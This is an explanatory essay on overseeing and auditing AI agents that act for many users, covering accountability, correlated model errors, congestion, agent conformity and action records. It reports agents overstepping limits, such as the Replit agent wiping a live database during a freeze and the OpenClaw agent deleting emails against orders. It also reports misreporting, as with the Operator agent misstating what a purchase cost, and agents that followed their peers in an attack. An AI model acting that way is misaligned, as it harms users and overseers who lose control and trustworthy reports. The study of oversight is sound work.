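# Overseeing and auditing the consequences of AI tools that act for many users

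## Background: from an instruction to its consequences

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as sending a message, buying something, filing a form or deleting a file, whereas a chatbot only answers. Joshi (2025), in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. A chatbot might suggest routes, while developers now design agents to find the cheapest fare, book it, enter the traveller's passport details and email the boarding pass. An agent's mistake can therefore leave somebody with a ticket they have already paid for, rather than just a wrong answer on a screen. Anyone who oversees agents has to trace how their actions affect people, many of whom never gave an instruction.

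It is hard to say how many agents are at work. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, first appeared in November 2025 and gives one indication. In March 2026, Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described Moltbook, which a developer had OpenClaw build as a discussion site for agents. In less than a week, Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents, which had posted only about 100,000 messages. The number of registrations is not the number of users, and it is better evidence of how fast agents can multiply than of how much work they do.

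### Four parties and an invented example

Four parties matter when an agent acts. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the agent. The operator is the organisation that puts the agent into use; EU law calls it the deployer. The user is the person whose instruction the agent acts on. An affected third party is someone who bears a consequence of the agent's action but did not instruct it.

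The appeals assistant is an invented tool that contests parking fines for drivers. The invented city where it works issues 100,000 fines a month. Before the tool existed, drivers appealed 8% of them, or 8,000, and the tribunal kept up because it could decide 10,000 appeals a month. Now drivers appeal 12%, or 12,000, and the assistant files 5,000 of those. The tribunal can still decide only 10,000, so the backlog grows by 2,000 appeals a month.

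The company that built this invented assistant is the developer, the firm that offers it to drivers is the operator, and each driver who asks for an appeal is a user. The third parties, who are easy to overlook, include the drivers behind the other 7,000 appeals, who did not use the assistant but now wait longer for a decision. The tribunal's staff and the city, which collects its money later, are also third parties.

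### What instructions leave out

Suppose one of these invented drivers types "get this fine cancelled". She does not add that the appeal should be truthful, that it should cost less than the fine, or that she wants to see it before it goes out in her name. She would not need to say this to a person. Her instruction is underspecified, meaning that it does not state limits or aims that she cares about or that other people have a right to.

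Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, identify three points at which delegation can go wrong: the person has to work out what she wants, she has to convey it, and the system has to turn it into actions. Working out what she wants is harder than it sounds, because people weigh many goals against one another, often without noticing, and tend to voice only the one on their mind. When people convey what they want to each other, they rely on shared context. Korinek and Balwit imagine a man called Tim who is getting ready for a night out at 11 p.m. and tells his phone to "call Jon". The phone rings his boss, but Tim meant his brother, listed in his contacts as "Jonathan". A human assistant would have known not to ring a work contact at that hour.

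They wrote in 2022, and language models have since become much better at that sort of guess. This helps with the limits a user would have set if she had thought of them, but it helps less with limits that come from other people's rights. The tribunal in the invented example has a right to a truthful statement even if the driver doesn't care about truth, so understanding her wishes perfectly would not ensure one.

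Longer instructions don't solve the problem either. Delegation is useful only if the agent has some freedom to use its abilities, as Korinek and Balwit point out. A driver who had to spell out every limit would save little effort by having the agent write her appeal. But the same freedom allows the agent to do harm when its goals diverge from the user's.

### Task, operation, outcome

An agent works through a chain of small steps, and people can approve or forbid things at different points along it. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) separates three levels. The user states a task in ordinary language. Permissions apply to operations and determine which commands the agent may run, which systems it may access, and which steps need confirmation. Consequences build up at the level of outcomes. Huang objects that oversight mostly happens at the level of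 operations, so a record could contain forty-seven approvals without showing what they led to.

In the invented appeals assistant example, the task is "get this fine cancelled". The operations are reading the notice, fetching a photograph of the street sign, choosing a ground of appeal, filling in the form and submitting it. The driver can inspect each operation and approve it in good faith. Some weeks later she learns her own outcome, either a cancelled fine or a fine to pay. The longer queue at the tribunal is also an outcome, but no approval screen shows it because no single filing produces it.

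### Four documented cases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, which prohibited any changes to the live system. The agent changed it anyway, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was not possible. He then recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

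Masad and Lemkin agree that the deletion happened, but its cause is much less certain. The widely repeated explanation that the agent "panicked" comes from text the agent generated when Lemkin questioned it, and the agent's output had been wrong about the rollback. Details have also changed as the story was retold. Huang's essay, citing Fortune, says that the agent fabricated four thousand user records to cover up the damage, but Fortune's news report of 23 July contains no such claim. According to NDTV, Lemkin did allege that the agent had been creating fake data and reports to cover up bugs.

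**Kiro, December 2025.** Even the cause of this incident is disputed. The Financial Times report *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers at Amazon's cloud business let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a system customers use was down for 13 hours. Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It added that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had enquired about it, and that the newspaper's claim of a second event was "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro requests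 authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. A role with overly broad permissions explains why the deletion was possible but not why that step was taken, and Amazon's post does not address that part of the sources' account. Outsiders must weigh the word of anonymous employees against that of a company that sells the tool.

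In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, ended "don't action until I tell you to". The agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails. She messaged it from her phone to tell it to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer hosting it and killed the processes.

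Yue explained that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered "compaction". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that an agent has a context window, a working memory for the session, which holds the conversation and all the data the agent is handling. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses detail. Yue's order to wait was among those older contents. If she had put it in the agent's separate memory file, it would in effect have survived. Other users told her afterwards that a plain "stop" is a built-in command in OpenClaw.

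Her account is plausible, though she did not consider it complete. She had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's settings files, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as unsure whether she had missed one.

OpenAI's Operator, from early 2025, is an agent that uses a web browser and is unrelated to the role of operator. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler recounts asking it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". To search, it needed his logins for grocery services, and he had not considered that these would also give it access to his saved credit cards. It found eggs at $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to another site and bought a dozen for $13.19. With the tip and the fees for priority, delivery,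 service and a bag, he paid $31.43, but the agent reported $19.68.

OpenAI's rules required Operator to ask before any significant or irreversible action, including purchases. The company told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally" fails to send confirmations, which suggests that the egg purchase was not the only such failure.

The Replit, Kiro and OpenClaw cases are weaker evidence than Huang supposes for the claim that oversight is applied at the wrong level. In each case, a working control would have stopped a specific operation: a write to a live database, a deletion under too broad a role, or a bulk deletion without approval. The egg purchase is the same kind of failure. Masad's remedy and Amazon's, which included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, are sensible controls on operations.

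Huang's stronger claim is that a series of individually acceptable operations can end in a result nobody authorised. Testing this requires a case in which every control works, and the invented appeals assistant is designed to provide one. Its 5,000 filings can make the queue grow even if nothing goes wrong in any of them.

The public record of agent failures, including the famous cases, leans heavily towards harm to the people who gave the instructions. A user who loses an inbox notices within minutes and posts about it, but a stranger who waits two extra months for a hearing has no way of connecting the delay to an agent. The record is therefore not a reliable guide to where most of the harm falls.

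### Two kinds of alignment

"Alignment" usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. Korinek and Balwit distinguish two kinds, based on whose goals those are. A system has direct alignment when its goals fit those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals fit those of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" to mean a single party that creates, runs and controls the system. When the developer, operator and user are different people, direct alignment is more complicated because the three may want different things.

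Their best illustration pairs the same software with two different reactions from its operator. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and it also increases political polarisation. In the first version, he is dismayed. He gave the system too narrow a goal and got a side effect he did not want, which is a failure of direct alignment. In the second, he finds out about the polarisation and changes nothing. The system is now doing what its operator wants, so the failure is social.

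The two ideas differ over externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the decision. Social alignment requires a balance of good and harm that society would accept, not the elimination of all externalities. Korinek and Balwit give the example of two firms with competing AI systems. Each firm takes customers from the other, and society permits this as long as consumers benefit and the firms keep to the law.

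The invented tribunal's queue is therefore hard to judge. Some of the 4,000 additional appeals a month presumably come from drivers whom the city fined wrongly and who would once have paid to avoid the paperwork. It is good that these drivers now appeal, but their appeals make others wait longer, and people will disagree about how to weigh the two. Economics has no formula to settle this. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no general method of combining individual preferences yields a complete and rational ranking for society, unless one person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking and hold a system to the preferences that are broadly shared. In the invented city, nearly everybody would agree that appeals must be truthful and that a driver should get a decision within a reasonable time, but people would disagree about how many appeals are too many.

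Suppose the developer of the invented assistant fixes every fault in it. The assistant never misstates a fact, always asks before it files, and wins more often. Every user is better off, so more drivers sign up and the queue grows faster. Progress on direct alignment has made the social problem worse, and making the assistant even more obedient will not help.

Korinek and Balwit trace social misalignment either to an operator breaking an existing norm or to a new capability having effects that existing norms do not cover. The invented queue is a case of the second kind. No rule forbids a well-founded appeal, so an overseer looking for a culprit will not find one.

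### Who has to answer, and for what

Someone may still need to explain the queue, even though nobody is to blame for it. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) strictly defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but nothing in the definition is specific to them.

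Bovens excludes several things that are often called accountability. Publishing information is transparency, which falls short because no particular forum has to examine what is published. Consulting people beforehand is participation, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. Accountability also requires that the actor could face consequences; otherwise the actor is only supplying information. These consequences need not be formal penalties or come from the forum itself, since many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress.

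By this standard, the four cases contain a good deal of explanation but not much accountability. Masad answered Lemkin on social media and promised him a refund and a postmortem. OpenAI answered one newspaper and Amazon rebutted another. Bovens allows that an obligation can be informal and that bad publicity can count as a consequence, so the press did act as a forum of sorts. But neither newspaper could compel the company to answer further questions. Fortune's account mentions no forum for the executives whose records vanished from Lemkin's database.

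The agent cannot be the actor, because software cannot face consequences. After the deletions, OpenClaw sent Yue an apology that ended "It won't happen again", but this promise was only more generated text. Unusually, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists Yue both as a deployer of the system and as a person it harmed. Where the parties are separate, each has a motive to blame the others or the machine. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, calls blaming the machine "accountability laundering", in which companies say that "the algorithm did it" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

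A forum needs evidence to ask good questions, and it can get that evidence from four kinds of work that people often fail to distinguish.

| Kind of work | What it is | A question it would ask about the invented appeals assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System audit | An independent check of a model, its safeguards or a company's procedures | In tests, does the assistant ask the driver before it files? |
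| Outcome audit | An independent check of what a tool's use has done to users and affected third parties | How much longer do drivers who write their own appeals now wait? |
| Monitoring | Continuing observation of a tool in use, usually by its developer or operator | Did the number of filings jump this week? |
| Investigation | A reconstruction of a particular event after somebody has noticed harm | Why did a batch of appeals name the wrong street? |

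An audit must be independent. Amazon's internal review of the Kiro incident was an investigation, perhaps a thorough one, but it was not an audit, because a company that examines its own conduct is not answering to a forum. Even system audits, the most familiar of the four, are rare for agents. Huang cites the MIT AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents, which found no third-party testing for 23 of them and no disclosed internal safety evaluation for 25. Companies may have evaluated some of those 25 without disclosing it.

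More system audits would not solve the tribunal's problem, because the hypothetical assistant could pass every test in the same month that the queue grows by 2,000. An outcome audit would detect that growth, but drivers may be appealing more for other reasons, such as a batch of badly placed signs. Unless someone has recorded which appeals the assistant filed, the auditor cannot tell how much it contributed to the delay.

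## How harm changes when many people use the same tool

An auditor who read one filing by the hypothetical appeals assistant would learn almost nothing about how 5,000 such filings affect the city. Scale changes harm in five ways. Failures too rare to show up in a test happen every month. Many failures can happen at once because they share a cause. Acts that are harmless on their own add up to congestion. Agents react to one another. The damage can also spread so thinly that nobody reports it or can trace it.

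### Rare failures become routine

Suppose 1 in 500 of the invented assistant's filings contains a statement the user never made, for instance that a tree was hiding the sign. A driver who appeals once can reasonably ignore that risk, but the tribunal can't, because it receives 5,000 of these filings a month and so an average of ten such statements (5,000 × 1/500). If the errors occur independently, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 1/500 × 499/500), or about 3. The tribunal would then receive between 7 and 13 false statements in roughly three months out of four, and none in about one month out of 22,000.

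Tests before launch can easily miss a failure this rare. A developer who checks 100 filings has an 82% chance of finding no false statements, and would have to check about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that no general procedure can certify a complex AI system for every condition it may meet. Some failures will therefore remain, and at large scale even rare ones can add up to a substantial risk. The proofs he cites concern worst cases, and he accepts that developers can solve narrow, well-specified problems. Contesting a parking fine is fairly narrow, so the developer in the example could probably do much better than 1 in 500. But at a rate of 1 in 5,000, if the assistant spread to other cities and filed 50,000 appeals a month, tribunals would still receive ten false statements each month.

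A tool that is 99.8% accurate can still make ten false statements to a tribunal every month, so an overseer should ask how many failures there were and who they affected, as well as what the failure rate was.

### Failures share a cause

That calculation assumes that filings fail independently, but they often don't in software. Suppose the invented assistant normally makes no false statements, but each month there is a 1 in 500 chance that a faulty update puts false statements in all 5,000 filings. The average is still 10 false filings a month, but the standard deviation is now 5,000 × √(1/500 × 499/500), or about 223, because the monthly number is either 0 or 5,000. This is a common-cause failure, in which many cases fail at once because they share one model, update or rule.

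Even slight dependence between filings, far short of complete dependence, makes the number of failures vary much more. If n filings each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two failures is ρ, the variance of the number of failures is np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)ρ]. With ρ at only 0.01, the standard deviation in the example is about 23, seven times what it would be if the filings failed independently.

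A clean record is poor evidence that this kind of tool is safe. The invented tool with the dangerous updates has a 98% chance of making no false statements in a year, so it would look safer than the tool that makes ten a month. Sampling its past filings would not help either. An overseer has to look at what the filings have in common, such as the model, the template and the rule for choosing a ground of appeal. It also matters whether the operator tries each update on a few filings first, because a bad update that reached only 1% of a month's filings would spoil 50 appeals instead of 5,000.

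In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated programme for recovering welfare overpayments, one faulty rule affected hundreds of thousands of people without the need for AI. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme began in mid-2015 and compared the incomes people had reported with tax office data.

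The fault lay in "income averaging", which spreads a year's income evenly over the year. A hypothetical worker might earn A$26,000 in six months, then lose her job and honestly claim benefits for the other six. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income throughout her claim. The same rule gives the right answer for people with steady wages, so a check on a few of them would have found nothing wrong.

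*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a Royal Commission, estimates that the Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The number of people affected is not settled, as the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to "more than 500,000 victims". Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

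### Different models make similar mistakes

Having drivers use several assistants built on different models reduces the danger of a single shared model less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, looking at cases where two models were both wrong. Each question had three wrong answers, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The actual models agreed 60% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. This is a problem because operators want to buy accurate models.

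Random guessing is a weak baseline for measuring agreement between models, because some wrong answers appeal to almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For each pair among 38 models, they estimated the expected agreement from how often the other 36 models converged on the same wrong answer. On average, pairs still agreed more often than this estimate predicted.

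Tieman and Markou also looked for which differences between models go with fewer shared errors. Models whose answers differed more in meaning shared just as many errors. They then compressed pairs of answers together, as one compresses computer files, to see how many patterns in the text two models shared. After they corrected for simple letter frequencies, the excess of shared errors was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. This is a correlation across pairs, and nobody has yet shown that an operator who picks models that differ more on this measure gets a more reliable system.

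The legal evidence is closer to the case of the appeals assistant. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That figure is not corrected for chance, and some of the hardest questions were unfair because they depended on documents the models had not seen. The voting result is more useful. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

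AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, whereas earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among people. GPT-4o is now an old model, but nothing in Kim and colleagues' results suggests that better models err more independently.

When tools share errors, the people affected can't avoid them by going elsewhere. Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. In the invented city, a driver with a valid but unusual ground of appeal might get the same bad advice from every assistant. Using several suppliers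 therefore doesn't guarantee protection against shared errors. Auditors can test for them by giving all the suppliers' tools the same difficult cases and comparing the wrong answers.

### A shared tool can do harm without failing

A shared tool can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for a simple case in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as a field of identical crops can be destroyed by a single disease. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who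 is still available.

When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's runner-up, whereas with independent rankings it can choose from its own list. If two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the next one down, under common models of such rankings. The second firm therefore does better with its own favourite than with the runner-up on a shared list. A small gain in accuracy does not make up for losing this independence.

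The theorem also requires that a firm choosing second benefits if its rival ranks candidates less accurately. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will adopt whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it.

This proof covers only two imaginary firms, and it uses "social welfare" to mean only the quality of the people they hire. The loss also disappears if the algorithm is good enough, because the firms then hire the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in its own model of hiring. It concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, but it does not settle the question for other models. The two results are compatible because a loss can occur without being large. Kim and colleagues also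 cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture benefits applicants on average, because those who get offers have more employers to choose from.

Even if each user does better with the tool when no one else changes what they do, overseers cannot conclude from this that the whole group does better when everyone uses it.

### Harmless acts add up to congestion

Before the hypothetical assistant was introduced, the tribunal could decide 2,000 more appeals a month than it received. It now receives an extra 4,000 a month. The spare capacity absorbs the first 2,000 without delaying anyone, but the other 2,000 lengthen the queue every month. After six months, 12,000 appeals are waiting. If the tribunal takes them in order, a driver who files then waits 1.2 months for it to reach hers. After a year, the queue is 24,000 and the wait is 2.4 months.

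She waits that long whether or not she used the assistant. Even if appeals fell back to 8,000 after a year, the tribunal would clear only 2,000 of the backlog each month and would need another year to catch up.

Total appeals rose by only 4,000, so it would be wrong to blame the assistant for all 5,000 that it filed. About 1,000 of its users would presumably have appealed anyway. The same reasoning applies to agentic flooding, a surge in requests that strains a service and that AI makes possible by making requests easier to submit.

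The warning sign is demand approaching capacity. In the example, demand rose from 80% to 120% of capacity, and the harm began as it passed 100%. The assistant's own records don't show the tribunal's capacity, so someone has to ask the tribunal.

### Agents react to one another

So far the drivers' agents have ignored one another. Agents that read the same information may also adjust to what they expect others to do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this with a simple traffic game. Fifty agents, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N drivers use it, so an even split gives everybody a 60-minute trip, and a road that everybody uses takes 100 minutes.

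Each agent saw its own recent travel times. The researchers varied only a daily message to all the agents, and ran each of four versions ten times. With no message, nearly every agent switched roads in every round, so the crowd moved back and forth between the roads and the average trip took 96 minutes. Telling the agents both roads' times from the day before cut this to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road cut it to 64.

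Then the researchers added a sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers would see the same information and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. The average trip rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road. With a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes and could cut that to 26.4 by being the only one to switch. But the warning discouraged switching, so hardly any agents did, and all ten groups were still crowded onto one road after 100 rounds.

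Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game for 40 rounds, with a bonus for short trips. Six groups saw the numbers and six saw the tip and the warning. Their trips averaged 62.0 and 61.8 minutes respectively, about what they would have achieved by tossing coins. Some people habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced, though the experiment does not establish this. The agents were much more alike, and 98 out of 100 followed the tip less than a tenth of the time when it came with the warning.

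In a further 24 groups, Ezaki and colleagues mixed people and agents. All of them saw the tip and the warning.

| Agents among the 20 drivers | Average trip, all drivers (minutes) | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | – |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |
| 20 | about 96 | – | about 96 |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With ten agents, the overall average trip time barely changed, but the agents' trips were already nine minutes longer than the people's. Here the harm would fall on the people who delegated, unlike in the invented tribunal, where people who never used the tool also wait.

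How badly a group does depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also moved away from the recommended road after the warning, but their trips lengthened by only about 3 and 5 minutes. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5.4-mini did not get stuck, but the warning still lengthened its trips. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, so better models may not solve the problem. The results are also limited because every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged second-guessing. The people and the all-agent groups played at different times and with different incentives. Nobody has yet run the game with a mixture of models.

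Agents can also follow one another directly. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) put agents in groups, told each one the others' opinions and asked for its own. Across nine models, the formula ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]} described the probability that an agent chose the first of two opinions, where m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the agent's own leaning. When β is large and h is small, a group that starts out favouring the opinion its agents lean against can continue to favour it.

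De Marzo and colleagues also added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 and later removed them. On one question, the group switched sides and did not switch back. On another, about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. An agent's opinion has no consequences for it, so this is weak evidence about agents that file and buy things. A real incident offers a hint about such agents, though. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Großmann quotes one agent's text from an investigation by the research organisation METR: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

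Much simpler software has had similar effects in markets. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. They also cite Germany, where petrol prices rose as pricing algorithms responded to one another without any explicit agreement.

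Testing one agent at a time cannot find any of this. An overseer needs tests in which many agents share a resource, results for each group of people as well as the average, and a list of the public messages that all the agents read. Those messages can have a large effect. When Ezaki and colleagues warned only 5 of 20 agents and gave the others the numbers, the average trip took 65 minutes, compared with 71 when they warned nobody and 95 when they warned everybody. If the invented tribunal announced a short queue at one of its offices, it should expect thousands of assistants to interpret the notice in the same way.

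### Harm too thin to report or trace

After its first month over capacity, the invented tribunal has a backlog of 2,000 appeals, which is about six days' work. A driver who files the next day waits six days longer than she would have before, but she has nothing to compare this with and no reason to complain. The 12,000 drivers who file in the second month wait at least 72,000 extra days in total. Each month adds another six days to the wait, so no one sees a sudden change to report.

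Reporting rules can miss the same kind of harm. In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues objected that the European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents assumed one system, one event and a simple link between cause and effect. They also found that the draft gave outsiders no structured way to report. Their article is an opinion piece by people who wanted the draft changed, but their objection matters for cases like the queue, which didn't happen on a particular date and involved no system failure.

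Even when somebody notices harm, they may not be able to trace its source. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe how companies assemble AI products from parts that different organisations control, such as a model, a safety filter, a database and a set of instructions. They use the word "cascade" for the way these parts act on one another's outputs, so that effects build up, weaken or cancel along the chain. Their example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the result as a crisis, and the system files a formal report about what was a moment of stress.

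A false statement in the invented assistant's filings could arise the same way. A map service supplies an old photograph with no sign in it. The model describes the photograph correctly, the operator's template turns the description into "there was no sign", and the driver approves the form. Each part worked roughly as it should. Neumann and Singh point out that organisations can usually see only the parts they manage, so typically nobody sees the whole chain. Testing the finished product would reveal the false statement but not where it came from.

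An overseer who waits for complaints will therefore miss this kind of harm. They can find it by checking the shared resource, where small delays add up to a noticeable total. A map of the chain that shows which organisation controls each part, and what that organisation can see, helps to trace the cause.

### When scale helps

Scale can also make errors easier to find and correct. False statements from one tool will probably resemble one another, so someone who reads them together can find the pattern, and a single correction then protects every later user. Drivers who write their own appeals make different mistakes, which can't all be corrected at once. Speed matters most for common-cause failures. If the operator of the invented assistant had withdrawn the faulty update after one day, the update would have spoiled about 170 filings instead of 5,000.

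For this to work, the error must be visible, somebody must see many cases together, and that person must be able and willing to stop the tool. Robodebt did not meet the last condition. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme drew heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging. The public had found the fault fairly quickly, but more than three years passed before that single decision removed the debts. Cancelling them could not undo the psychological harm that *Accountability and justice* describes.

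Fixing everything at once can also cause problems. In the traffic game, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with plain numbers halfway through some runs. The agents responded immediately, and almost all of them moved to the empty road, which became just as congested as the other had been. The average trip fell only later, from 92 minutes to between 67 and 74. Where users share a limited resource, an operator may do better to introduce a correction gradually.

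Different users' instructions can cancel out if users want opposite things or respond differently to the same information, as the groups of people in the traffic game seem to have done. Even identical agents stayed close to balance when they saw only the tip. But everybody who uses the hypothetical appeals assistant wants a fine cancelled, and nobody asks it to withdraw an appeal, so every filing lengthens the queue.

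Mistakes that cancel out in a total can still harm individuals. If the assistant's errors make one appeal wrongly succeed and another wrongly fail, the tribunal's success rate is unchanged, but one driver pays a fine she did not owe.

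## Recording what was authorised and what was done

Suppose a driver in the invented city loses a good case because the assistant chose the wrong ground of appeal. To get a correction, she must show what she asked for, what the assistant sent in her name and how the two differ. She can do this with an action record, which is a stored account of what an agent did, under whose authority and with what result.

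People use agents so that they don't have to watch every step. Shi and DiFranzo argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that the work of checking then moves into the software around the model, which they call the harness. The harness controls the agent's logins and tools, keeps its logs and can pause it. If it only keeps logs, users have to find and prove errors themselves, often when it is too late to stop them.

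### One filing in seven stages

Shi and DiFranzo follow a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. The invented filing described earlier could serve as an example. It falsely states "there was no sign" because a map service supplied an old photograph.

The record of permission should show who allowed what. The driver typed "get this fine cancelled", so the record should hold those words, the number of the fine, and any limits on what the assistant may do and for how long. An operator that stores only her login has recorded what the assistant was able to do, but not what she allowed. If her account with the city also lists her brother's fines, the assistant could use the same login to appeal those, and nobody could tell from the record whether she had agreed to that.

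The action is the step that changed something, in this case submitting the form. The assistant may have loaded thirty pages first, but the record has to single out the submission and keep the text exactly as the tribunal received it. A summary such as "appeal submitted" would leave out the false statement.

The trace links the request to its effect. For this filing, it would include the photograph and its date, the model and template versions, and the tribunal's receipt number. A developer's debugging log might list every click and still omit the photograph's date, the one detail that would lead an investigator to the map service.

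A checkpoint is a point where a person or rule can still stop the action. Here it must come before submission, and the driver must see the sentence about the sign. If the assistant only asks "Shall I go ahead?", the driver can't know there is anything to object to.

Validation means checking the action against evidence the agent did not rely on. If the same model looks at the same photograph again, it will probably miss the sign again. Checking the city's register of signs would reveal the error, but it would prevent the mistaken filing only if the check could block it.

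Once the tribunal has the form, recovery means withdrawing or correcting the statement. Shi and DiFranzo do not count a retry as recovery, and here a second submission would leave the false statement in place and add another appeal to the queue. The record should therefore show who can correct a filing and by what date.

Contestation means that anyone affected by the filing can challenge it and get a review, even if they never used the assistant. One example is the parking warden whose honesty the appeal calls into question. She has no account with the operator, so she needs a reference number on the filing, the name of the organisation that will review her complaint, and a remedy if she is right.

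These stages have to be linked to the same action. The hypothetical operator could truthfully advertise human approval, full logs and a complaints desk, but ask for approval only when the assistant spends money, not when it files. Not every step needs all seven stages. Reading a parking notice needs no approval, but an action that is hard to undo needs a stronger check beforehand.

### What researchers and companies disclose

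Shi and DiFranzo looked for these stages in 63 public documents about agents. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder judged how clearly each document showed each function.

| Function | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of authority (permission) | 17 | 38 | 8 |
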